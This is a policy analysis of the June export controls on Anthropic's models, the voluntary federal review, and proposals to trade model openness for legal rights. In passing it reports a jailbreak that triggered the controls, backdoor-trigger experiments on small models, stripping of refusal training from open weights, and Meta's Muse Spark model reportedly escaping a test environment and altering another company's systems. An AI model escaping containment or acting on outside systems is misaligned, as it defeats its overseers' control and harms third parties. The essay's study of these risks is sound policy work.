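### How Anthropic got its models back

Anthropic's engineers met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June and kept talking to them almost daily. On 26 June, Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for about 100 organisations named in an annex to a second letter. He kept the right to change the list at any time, and Fable 5 remained unavailable.

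On 30 June he lifted all the export restrictions, announcing that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day.

Lutnick's letter of 30 June lists three commitments by Anthropic, according to Spencer Fane. The company would look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic gives more detail:

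- Officials will get early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with the safeguards, and can test both before a broad release.
- Anthropic will tell the government about significant jailbreaks and share the safeguards it builds in response.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.

It had also trained a new classifier, which blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests during routine coding.

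The outcome looks a little like a patent bargain in which the government is the only reader. Anthropic gave officials information about its future models, and they let it go back to selling the current ones. The state had not granted Anthropic's exclusivity, but it turned out to have another source of leverage, since it could cut the company off from its customers. For a model earning $10 billion a year, eighteen days without sales would cost about $490 million:

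$10 billion × 18 / 365 ≈ $490 million

The real loss was probably smaller in proportion, because customers could fall back on Anthropic's older models.

On the day Lutnick eased the restrictions on Mythos 5, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would initially release its GPT-5.6 models only to selected partners. It added that it didn't want such reviews to become the long-term default. Officials approved a broad release on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

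### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick relied on two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the Commerce Department send a company what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, telling it that it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that its product will reach a foreign military intelligence service. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department sends such letters fairly often to companies that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to China, but had never sent one this broad.

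The main legal difficulty is that Anthropic hadn't sent anything abroad. A user types a request, Anthropic's computers process it, and the user gets an answer. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that in 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department advised companies that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if the department already had that power.

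The department could reply that access lets foreign developers copy a model's abilities through distillation, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this reply weak. Export rules on disclosure to foreigners inside the United States cover source code, which programmers write and read, but not the finished program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If the possibility of laborious copying doesn't bring the finished program under those rules, it is hard to see why it should make access to a hosted model an export.

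A separate problem was that Lutnick applied the regulation to all foreigners worldwide, although it is about military intelligence in a short list of countries.

No court settled any of this. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order cancelled (The Next Web, 2026). It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The missile-defence inventors' case against their secrecy order had ended in much the same way.

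### Compared with a secrecy order

| | Secrecy order | The June letter |
|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | Disclosing an invention, and often selling it | Foreigners' access to two hosted models |
| Trigger | A patent application that an agency considers harmful to national security | A reported jailbreak, and a finding that foreign military intelligence might use the models |
| Notice | None before the order | About 90 minutes to comply |
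| Duration | One year, renewable without limit | "Until further notice", in practice 18 days |
| Appeal | To the Patent Office, then the Secretary of Commerce | Apply to the Commerce Department for a licence, negotiate, or sue |
| Compensation | A legal right, though inventors seldom collect | None in the export control law |

On paper, secrecy orders protect inventors better than export controls protected Anthropic. Unlike an inventor under a secrecy order, Anthropic had no renewal date and no right to claim compensation, and the official who hears inventors' final appeals had signed its letter. Congress has also exempted export control decisions from the usual law on challenging federal agencies in court, so a company has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or broke the Constitution.

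In practice, Anthropic was far better off than most inventors under a secrecy order. Its models were back in less than three weeks, probably because it had hundreds of millions of users, publicity from the first evening, and engineers who could meet officials every day. Publicity also seems to have helped Davida and Nicolai in 1978. A small developer with a few thousand customers might have waited much longer.

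In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of the US House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions that show how much was left unexplained. They asked what evidence he had, whether he had evaluated other models by the same standard, whether anyone had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily, and what criteria he would use to end the restriction. An inventor under a secrecy order would have some of the same questions, since the agencies rarely explain their decisions either.

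Anthropic argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent, fair process that is set out in law and based on technical facts.

### The voluntary review

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026) on the same subject. It creates a voluntary review for developers. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which AI systems count as "covered frontier models". A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. The government must protect the developer's confidential information and intellectual property.

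By the earlier calculation, a 30-day wait would cost a developer about 9% of a short-lived model's value if it could otherwise have released the model immediately. It would lose much less if it was going to spend the month on its own tests anyway. In return, the developer gets help with security and, presumably, a smaller risk of receiving a letter like Anthropic's.

Under one clause of the order, nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing of new models. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the June letter a "stark contradiction" of this clause and describes the whole arrangement as a licensing system that is voluntary in name only. The contradiction is more political than legal, because the clause limits only that section and Lutnick used a power from a different law. But the criticism of the word "voluntary" is fair, because a developer deciding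 whether to join knows what happened to Anthropic. Joining may not protect a developer either, since a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

Officials showed the finished framework to industry on 4 August but had still not published it by mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders didn't know, including which models it covers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had warned in July that the review could miss risks if major developers stayed out, if officials defined covered models narrowly, or if 30 days was too short. Members of the US Senate (2026) wrote to six senior officials in August to complain of an "ad hoc and unpredictable approach".

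### The exception for open weights

The framework covers only closed models, according to people who described it for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It also states that nothing in it restricts open models once developers release them.

Patent law does almost the reverse, since officials screen applications before publication. Anthropic hosted Fable 5 and could withdraw it worldwide in an evening, so a mistake in reviewing it could be corrected. For open weights, a review could change the outcome only in the month before release.

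One argument for the exception is that many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and a voluntary American review would not reach them. Joseph Hoefer, a policy adviser quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for models from Moonshot or Alibaba. If only American developers went through the review, they would release later than Chinese competitors. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the administration was more worried about a few closed American companies dominating AI than about Chinese competition.

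The exception may not last. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies at the August meeting they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

### Are weights speech?

If the government tried to stop a developer from posting its weights, the developer would probably invoke the First Amendment. Courts have not decided whether weights are speech. The nearest precedents are about encryption software, which developers once needed a government licence to publish abroad.

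In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a mathematician who wanted to post the source code of an encryption program challenged the rule requiring a government licence to do so. A panel of appeals judges held that the requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint. However, the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed the rules. A different appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court accepted that code is speech but still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The judges reasoned that the government may regulate what a program does, as long as it isn't trying to suppress what the program expresses.

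Weights fit these cases awkwardly. They resemble a finished program more than source code, in that nobody writes them and nobody can learn what the developer thinks by reading a trillion numbers. But researchers do publish weights for others to study, and those studies reveal things about how models work that a description could not. A court that followed *Corley* might well hold that weights have some protection, but that the government can restrict them because of what they can do. The court would probably want evidence of a specific danger, and showing that a model is very capable might not be enough.

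The June letter raised the question only indirectly, because Anthropic had no plans to publish its weights. Legion argued that the models and their answers were "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from some economic sanctions. As the Harvard Law Review notes, that exemption belongs to a different statute from the one Lutnick used. Export rules have a separate exception for published software, which fits posted weights much better than a hosted model that nobody outside the company has seen. A developer might therefore be able to avoid the licence requirement by publishing the model's weights, though whether export controls could contain them after publication is both a practical and a legal question.

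Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, accepts that the status of weights is unclear. He argues that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections anyway, rather than wait for the courts.

*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Supreme Court required the board to decide quickly and, if it wanted to ban a film, to go to court and prove that the film was unprotected. The same protections would let a developer publish model weights after a fixed number of days unless the government persuaded a judge to stop it. The judge might have to see classified evidence and would need technical help to understand it. But the government would have to produce that evidence within days, which Lutnick never had to do.

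## What could a rule that trades openness for protection look like?

None of the laws described so far gives a frontier developer a new right in return for opening a model. A conditional-openness rule would either do that or simply require developers to open their models, in whole or part, on certain conditions. Anyone drafting one would face six choices that patent law has already made:

- What triggers the duty to disclose? An inventor takes it on by applying for a patent.
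- What does the developer disclose? An inventor supplies a specification and occasionally a sample.
- When? Usually 18 months after the earliest filing.
- To whom? Everyone.
- What does the developer receive? An inventor gets a temporary right to exclude others.
- What happens if disclosure is dangerous? The government can issue a secrecy order.

The second choice is more complicated for AI than for a clog. *Untangling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, divides an AI system into eight components, including the data, the source code, the weights and the records of how people use it. A government could require a developer to open some of these while allowing it to keep the rest closed.

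The table compares six designs. The rows on deposits and compulsory licences are sketches based on patent practice, because nobody seems to have worked out either in full for AI models.

| Design | Trigger | What the developer opens | When | To whom | What it receives | Exception for hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analog model | Deploying a frontier model | A much smaller model with the same training data | Within 1–3 months | Everyone | Nothing | A security check before release |
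| Tiered release | Finishing a capable model | Hosted access, then perhaps weights | As the safety evidence allows | Vetted users, then everyone | Nothing | The weights stay closed |
| Deposit | Deploying a frontier model | The weights | At once, with publication later | A trusted body, then everyone | Negotiable | The trusted body keeps the weights |
| Research access | A researcher's application | Use of the model's internals, without download | After vetting | Approved researchers | Nothing | Stricter vetting |
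| Compulsory licence | An emergency or abuse of a monopoly | The weights, or hosted access | After a ruling | Rivals that apply | A royalty | The government refuses the licence |
| Antitrust safe harbour | The developer asks for it | Capable open-weight models | On a regular schedule | Everyone | Protection from antitrust claims | Models must pass an independent risk evaluation |

### A small model in place of the large one

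The most detailed of these proposals is *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025), by staff at the AI company Martian. It would require every developer that deploys a frontier model to also release a small relative of it, called an analog. The developer would train the analog on the same data, then refine it by distillation from the large model. The analog would have 0.5% to 5% as many weights as the large model, or 5 to 50 billion for the hypothetical 1-trillion-weight model described earlier.

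The developer would publish the analog's weights under a permissive licence, with a general description of the data and enough documentation to reproduce the training. The developer could keep the large model secret. The permitted range of sizes would also help hide that model's size, since an analog with 8 billion weights could belong to a model with anywhere from 160 billion to 1.6 trillion.

Upadhyay and colleagues put the cost of an 8-billion-weight analog at $92,759, of which $70,053 is for training it from scratch. This looks too low for what they propose. The training figure assumes 5,700 chip-hours. At the chip speed assumed for the hypothetical frontier model, that is enough for about 210 billion tokens, or 1% of the 20 trillion in the large model's training data. Using all the data would take far more:

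6 × (8 × 10⁹ weights) × (2 × 10¹³ tokens) ≈ 10²⁴ calculations

This would cost about $1.1 million at $2 a chip-hour, which is still less than 1% of the $133 million for the large model, so the mistake doesn't invalidate the proposal. An analog at the top of the size range would cost about $6.7 million.

The documentation could be a harder problem. Upadhyay and colleagues want outsiders to be able to reproduce the analog, but they also promise that developers can keep their training methods proprietary. If the methods that make the large model good also go into the analog, a developer can't give outsiders what they need to reproduce it without revealing those methods. The developer would probably publish a simplified recipe, and regulators would have the same trouble spotting the omissions as patent examiners do.

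They also suggest enforcing the rule in the United States through the Export Control Reform Act, the law behind the June letter to Anthropic. Using an export control law to make companies publish something would stretch that law considerably.

### Do safety findings carry over?

An analog is useful for safety only if findings from it also hold for the large model. Upadhyay and colleagues say that safety methods transfer "reliably", citing mainly two sets of experiments with steering vectors. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity while it runs to shift its behaviour, for example towards refusing harmful requests.

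Narmeen Oozeer, who also co-wrote the proposal, led the first set. Her team planted a hidden trigger in a model with 0.5 billion weights, so that a certain input made it misbehave, and found a steering vector that suppressed the misbehaviour. They then trained a small network to translate the vector for two larger models, with 1.5 billion and 3 billion weights. The trigger had worked almost every time in both models, but it worked less than 5% of the time with the translated vector. In the other set, a team led by Andrew Lee moved seven steering vectors from models with 1 or 3 billion weights to one with 8 billion, where they worked about as well as vectors made for that model.

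These are good results, but the test conditions were far from those the proposal would involve. In every transfer, the small model was at least 12% of the size of the large one, whereas the proposal would cap analogs at 5%. The largest model that received a vector had 8 billion weights, less than a hundredth as many as the hypothetical frontier model. Lee's team did find that models of up to 70 billion weights arrange the numbers standing for individual words in similar ways. This is a reason to expect some transfer at larger sizes, but it doesn't show that a safety fix would still work after being transferred.

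Transfer also depends on the kind of finding. Researchers in these experiments already knew which behaviour they wanted to change, and both models were capable of it. If a frontier model can break into a well-defended company network and its analog can't, studying the analog won't reveal how dangerous the frontier model is. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the difference between a model's dangerous abilities with and without safeguards grows with the model's size. Tests on a small analog would therefore tend to understate what someone could do with the large model after stripping its safeguards.

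There is also a practical obstacle, because translating a steering vector requires access to the internals of both models, and only the developer has access to the frontier model's. Outsiders could invent a method on the analog, but the developer would have to try it on the frontier model and report honestly whether it worked.

Upadhyay and colleagues concede that some behaviours may appear only in the largest models and that research on transfer is at an early stage. Analogs are a weak way for outsiders to check a particular frontier model. The case for them is much stronger if the aim is to give researchers realistic models for developing methods.

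The proposal's main precedent is Llama. Thousands of researchers have used it, and according to the paper, this has not measurably harmed Meta's sales of AI services. But Meta makes most of its money from advertising. A company that depends on selling access to its models has more to lose from releasing a free model related to its best one.

### Opening in stages

With a tiered release, the large model itself can eventually become open, but only to the extent that there is evidence it is safe. Tse and colleagues, from the Beijing-based Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, sort models into green, yellow and red zones. A developer publishes the weights of a green model in full, releases a yellow model in stages or only to approved users, and suspends the release of a red one. Because anyone can remove a downloaded model's safeguards, developers have to sort models by what the models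 could do after tampering.

Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. Vetted security partners first tested it in controlled settings, other users then got hosted access, and the company published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations.

Thinking Machines, an American developer, describes a similar approach in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. Before releasing its Inkling models, it tested them itself, gave four outside organisations early access, and trained versions to comply with harmful requests. Even these versions gave no more help with weapons or hacking than models people could already download, so the company published the weights.

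This is a sensible procedure, but it isn't yet a rule. Thinking Machines doesn't specify what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next. The developer also decides whether its own evidence is good enough, and it receives nothing for opening the model. A company that prefers to keep its weights secret could stay at the hosted stage indefinitely, citing caution.

Some research doesn't require publishing the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) suggests two kinds of restricted access for the most capable models. Credentialed researchers could download the weights under security rules, much as medical researchers get access to the genetic data in the UK Biobank. Others could experiment on the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that prevents them from copying it. In a 2024 report, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency (NTIA)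 recommended that the government help independent researchers get access to certain closed models.

A developer would lose much less from a sandbox than from publication because it would keep its exclusivity. A sandbox would also let researchers study the real model, which an analog doesn't. But someone has to choose the researchers, and if the developer does, it may be slow to give its critics access. Neither a sandbox nor an analog would help a hospital that wants to run the model on its own patients' records.

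### Leaving the weights with somebody else

Patent applicants who can't describe a microbe well enough deposit a sample. An AI developer could similarly deposit its weights with a trusted body, which would publish them on a set date or if the developer went out of business. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes a related trust that would supply training data and might hold encrypted weights to check that a developer is using the model it said it had trained.

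The drawback is theft, since a depository holding every developer's weights would be a better target than any one of them.

A developer could avoid this by depositing a hash instead. A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file, and changing even one weight would change it. The developer would deposit the hash when it started selling the model. When it published the weights a year later, anybody could recalculate the hash to check that the file was the same. A thief couldn't reconstruct the weights from the hash, but neither could the depository if the developer had lost or destroyed them.

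A matching hash doesn't show that the model is any good or that customers were using it. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called ZKAUDIT that can prove more than a hash can. The developer publishes cryptographic commitments, which work rather like hashes, to its data and weights, along with a mathematical proof that the weights came from training on that data. It can later answer an auditor's question, such as whether the data included a certain book, and prove the answer without revealing the data. The developer does have to reveal the model's architecture. In a deposit system, a government could use this method to check a developer's claims during the period of secrecy.

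### Sharing with rivals, and a trade over antitrust

Under a compulsory licence, the government could order a dominant developer to supply its weights to any rival that paid a set royalty and promised to keep them secret. Fewer people would hold the weights than after a public release, so the risk of misuse would be lower. But a rival could study the weights, distil them and use what it learned in its next model, and the developer would struggle to prove it. A licence for hosted access only would be safer for the developer. It would also be close to what the developer already sells, except that its terms of service could no longer forbid customers to train competing models.

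The antitrust trade is the only design in the table that offers developers something they have been asking for. Antitrust law restricts cooperation between competitors, which makes companies nervous about working together even on security. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill meant to remove that worry. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, published in October 2026, proposes requiring developers that claim this protection to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once those models have passed independent risk evaluations.

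The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, mainly wants an American alternative to Chinese open models. It argues that American developers release open models too irregularly for other companies to plan around them. The law's effect would depend heavily on how it defined "capable", because a developer could satisfy a loose definition with a model that nobody wanted.

It isn't clear how much developers would give up for this protection. The lawyer Evan Miller thinks they already have more room to cooperate on safety than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). If he is right, few developers would open valuable weights to get the protection. Developers have also asked for a much broader exemption, which would let them slow down development together. The Trump administration dismissed that request as an attempt to keep competitors out, according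 to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A broader exemption would make developers willing to open more in return, but the public might lose more competition.

### What could a government pay with?

How much protection a company would need in return for opening its models depends partly on how it makes money. Some companies already benefit from open weights and need no further incentive. Thinking Machines publishes Inkling's weights and runs a service for customising models, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Nvidia, which makes the chips that models run on, has launched an alliance to promote open models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observes that how a company makes money helps predict its position. OpenAI and Anthropic make their money mainly by selling access to closed models,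 and both have called for more scrutiny of open ones, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). But a company's business model doesn't fully predict its position, since OpenAI also signed an industry letter that July against restricting open weights too early, as TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* reports.

For a developer that does depend on secrecy, timing matters a lot. The short-lived model in the earlier example was worth $7.7 billion if its weights stayed secret. If the developer publishes them after twelve months, and release ends the income, it loses only what it would have earned later:

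$7.7 billion × e^(−1.3) ≈ $2.1 billion

(The 1.3 is the sum of the rates for discounting, obsolescence and leaks.) A government would therefore need to offer about $2.1 billion in benefits instead of $7.7 billion.

Lighter duties would be worth far less than this. Safety reports and technical documents take staff time, but hardly billions of dollars' worth, so exemptions from them would mostly reward companies that were going to publish their weights anyway. A government could also exempt open models from testing, as the voluntary American review does. That might be worth more to developers, but it makes little sense. An article in Tech Policy Press points out that Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 got out of a test environment and altered another company's systems, and that Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. Meta will have less control over the open version, so testing it beforehand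 matters more.

Limits on liability could be more attractive. A developer that publishes weights can't see what people do with them, and may fear lawsuits over harm it had no way to stop. If it thought there was a 2% chance of having to pay $10 billion, it would value complete immunity at about $200 million. But immunity would leave victims uncompensated and give developers less reason to be careful. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), assessing a plan for mandatory government testing, notes that the testers couldn't block a release and that developers could go ahead if the tests ran late. It treats liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, as the backstop. A government that granted immunity would need stronger testing to replace liability.

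Training rights would be a more unusual reward for openness, since they belong to authors and publishers. In December 2025 an Indian government department proposed a mandatory licence that would let AI developers train on any work they had lawful access to. Plagiarism Today's *Is Compulsory Licensing for AI the Future?* explains that copyright owners couldn't refuse and would receive a fixed percentage of the revenue from AI. A study for the European Parliament also recommended compulsory licensing. Neither proposal requires developers to open their models, but a government could reserve the licence, or a lower royalty, for those that do.

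A discount on the royalty would be a weak incentive because the royalty depends on revenue, and a developer that gave its model away would owe little anyway. Legal certainty would be worth more, particularly to a company facing large copyright claims. Its value would depend on what the law otherwise required. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* proposes a new exclusive right for copyright owners to license AI training. If a country adopted it, an exemption would become very valuable, but copyright owners would lose the protection they had just gained.

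Public computing is easy to value. A government could pay for the hypothetical frontier model's entire $133 million training run and still cover only about 6% of the $2.1 billion, so a leading developer would probably decline the offer. It would suit universities and small companies, which often have good ideas but too few chips, and a government could reasonably require them to publish the work it funded.

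Protection against distillation has the opposite problem. Leading developers want it badly, but it is useless for a model whose weights are public, because copying the weights is easier than distilling the model. It works better as a reward for opening something else. A developer might release an analog or last year's model in return for protecting this year's.

### A new right in the weights

The remaining option, an exclusive right in weights that continues after publication, is the closest to a patent. Existing law probably doesn't provide such a right. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) argues that copyright is unlikely to protect most weights, because an algorithm rather than a person determines each number.

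The European Union has a separate right for databases, which lasts 15 years and requires a substantial investment in collecting, checking or presenting the contents. Money spent on creating the contents doesn't count, which would exclude the cost of training because training creates the weights. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?* suggests avoiding this problem by regarding training as organising information already in the data. Even if courts accepted that argument, the right belongs only to makers based in the EU, so OpenAI and Anthropic would need a new law to get this protection.

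The earlier comparison of patents and secrecy implies that a developer would publish a short-lived model on its first day in exchange for such a right only if the right preserved about 85% of the profit. That seems unrealistic, because a company could run a copy on its own machines and the developer might never find out. Developers can embed identifying marks in a model, but Tse and colleagues note that these are harder to maintain once people can modify the weights.

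Companies that sell access to a model are much easier to catch, since they have to advertise it. A narrower right could therefore cover only commercial hosting. Anybody could download the weights, study them and run them for their own purposes, but a cloud company would need the developer's permission to sell access. This would make open weights less useful, because the right would prevent competition between hosts until it expired. The Manhattan Institute credits that competition for the low price of Chinese models.

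### One rule, applied to two models

To see how these choices fit together, imagine the following rule. The numbers are placeholders, especially the twelve months.

- **Trigger:** a developer can choose to register a frontier model when it starts selling it.
- **What it opens:** an analog, then the full weights with instructions for running them. It deposits a hash of the weights when it registers.
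- **When:** the analog after three months and the weights after twelve.
- **To whom:** independent evaluators and vetted researchers from the start, and the public on those two dates.
- **What it receives:** protection against distillation until the weights come out, then the sole right to sell hosted access to the model for three years.
- **Hazards:** the government can ask a judge to postpone publication for six months at a time. It must show that the model, with its safeguards removed, would add substantially to what people can do with models they can already download.

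The first example is a harmless model that drafts and translates contracts extremely well but is no better at hacking or biology than models already on the internet. The evaluators get full access to the weights and train a copy to comply with every request, because just asking the normal version dangerous questions could miss a lot. They find no new dangerous capabilities. The analog appears in month three, at a cost of about $1 million, and the weights appear in month twelve. Anyone can then check the weights against the hash, and hospitals and law firms can run the model on their own machines.

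It is less certain that the developer would have registered. Suppose the model earns $10 billion a year, protection against distillation cuts the leak rate from 0.2 to 0.1, and the hosting right preserves half of the remaining profit.

first year = 10 × (1 − e^(−1.2)) / 1.2 ≈ $5.8 billion

next three years = 10 × e^(−1.2) × 0.5 × (1 − e^(−3.3)) / 1.1 ≈ $1.3 billion

| What the developer does | Value to it |
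|---|---|
| Keeps the weights secret | $7.7 billion |
| Publishes after a year and gets nothing | $5.6 billion |
| Publishes after a year and gets distillation protection | $5.8 billion |
| Publishes after a year and gets both rights | $7.1 billion |

The developer is still about $600 million short, so it would not register. It would register if the hosting right preserved about 71% of the profit, or if the government added something else, such as a limit on liability. The government would give up fairly little by limiting liability for a model that evaluators had found harmless. The result also depends heavily on how quickly models become obsolete. If this happened more slowly, the developer would have more profit left to lose after twelve months.

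Now suppose that in the evaluators' tests, the model breaks into simulated company networks that no downloadable model can get through. The developer can still sell hosted access with safeguards, and it gives security teams early access so they can find and repair weaknesses. Microsoft (2026) argues that defenders need models comparable to the attackers'. Early access would give them a head start. The analog has to pass the same tests as the large model, and if it fails, it stays closed too.

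In month ten, the government has to decide whether to go to court. By then the model may no longer be exceptional. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber abilities (cited in Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). If one of them has caught up, the government can't show that publication would add much risk, and the weights come out on time. The weakness of this comparison is that each release raises the baseline for the next. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk, each acceptable alone, can add up to a large one, so the government would also need to review the total from time to time.

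If no downloadable model has caught up, the government presents its evidence and the judge postpones publication until month eighteen. Vagle's argument for First Amendment protections points towards this kind of procedure. The government also has far longer to prepare than it had before the June letter, because evaluators have been studying the model since its first day on sale. Missing a deadline would still be serious, because the weights would then be released automatically.

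The postponement rewards the developer, which keeps its secrecy and its protection against distillation for another six months. On the same assumptions, the dangerous model is worth about $7.7 billion to the developer, roughly $500 million more than the harmless one. A developer that wanted to avoid publishing would have a reason to let its model become good at hacking, or at least not to dispute the evaluators' finding that it was. The government could cancel out the gain by charging a fee for each month of postponement. It could also suspend the protection against distillation, but that would make the most dangerous models the easiest to copy.

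## What would such rules do to safety and the spread of dangerous capabilities?

A judge who postpones the publication of a model's weights can change the date later, but nobody can take the weights back once they are published. Patent offices publish thousands of inventions a week without worrying much that publication can't be undone, because a reader still needs materials, equipment and know-how to build one.

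Weights work as soon as somebody loads them onto suitable machines. The most capable open models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity, according to Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026). But people can rent hardware by the hour. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion weights (The Wire China, *Can China Keep Its AI Open?*, 2026). At the size and price per weight assumed earlier for the hypothetical frontier model, it would fit on five eight-chip machines costing about $80 an hour.

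A patent owner can deter a shoe company with a warehouse and customers by threatening to sue, but a developer's licence terms won't deter a criminal who runs a model on rented machines under a false name.

Developers of hosted models rely on safeguards that they lose when they release the weights. They can no longer monitor what people ask, block dangerous requests with classifiers, ban users or withdraw the model, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Before releasing the model, they can still train it to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often reverse that training easily. AISI's testers didn't need to reverse it for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which occasionally refused a hacking task but complied after they repeated the request a few times.

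The comparison that supporters of open weights often make with open-source software only partly holds. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) points out that open-source software now supports most of the internet. When somebody finds a flaw in that software, the maintainers publish a fix and most users want to install it. But if somebody finds that an open model gives useful help with a poison, people who want that help will keep the old version.

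### What openness adds to safety

Outsiders can examine an open model without the developer's permission. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models, downloaded the weights of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and ran them on its own servers for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, two of Anthropic's closed models. On a software test that CAISI had written and kept private, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

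Testers can also test a hosted model, but they depend on the developer's arrangements. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 a few days before Moonshot released its weights, but ran only some of their tests because of Moonshot's hosting setup, according to their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Some safety research, including part of AISI's work, requires access to the weights.

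Defenders also benefit from a model they control. Looking for a software flaw to repair is much like looking for one to exploit, so the classifiers on hosted models block some legitimate security work. A bank may also not want to send a list of its weaknesses to an outside company. With an open model, its security staff can work on private machines and remove any refusals that get in their way. Attackers get the same advantages, so the balance depends largely on how fast defenders can repair what they find. Repairs may take days at a large software company and months at a small hospital with old equipment.

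Finally, nobody can cut off a model that its users have already downloaded. After the June letter that made Anthropic switch off its newest models, other developers advertised this. Within days, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to run on their own hardware, and Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, according to an article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law. A Japanese developer, Sakana, promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

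Dependence on a few providers is a weakness. Three handle about 88% of American companies' use of AI models through programming interfaces, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026). Its author works for Reflection, which develops open models, so he has an interest in the argument. A downloaded model doesn't improve by itself, so users who want its successor still depend on somebody to publish it.

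### Compared with what?

Whether a particular release is dangerous depends on what people can already do without it. Marginal risk is the danger that a release adds to the danger that would exist anyway:

marginal risk = risk if the developer releases the model − risk if it does not

Suppose hackers using existing tools have a 2% chance each year of causing a disaster at a water company, and a new open model would raise it to 2.1%. The marginal risk of releasing the model is 0.1 percentage points. If the existing tools were worse and the chance were only 0.5%, the same model would add 1.6 points by raising it to 2.1%.

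*Model Panic*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, uses this kind of reasoning against restrictions. It asks whether limiting access to one provider controls a capability or only controls who can get it easily. That is a good question, but making a capability harder to get can still prevent harm if most would-be attackers are lazy or unskilled.

Open models must also be compared with the models attackers can use. CAISI measured the abilities of closed American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, but a criminal who signs up for those models gets them with the safeguards on. An open model that is weaker than the best closed one can therefore still be the most useful model available to him.

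To estimate marginal risk, a government needs to know how far open models are behind closed ones. For each open model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found when a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a general index. The best open model on 3 December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level 93 days before that date. The gap was 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out in November, and it grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model.

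Other estimates are similar. The research organisation Epoch AI found an average gap of about four months on its index since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of the tasks that models can complete and found a gap of about 4.4 months, which meant closed models could handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. Mozilla campaigns for openness, but its estimate is close to Epoch's. For hacking, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch, puts the gap at the upper end of AISI's range.

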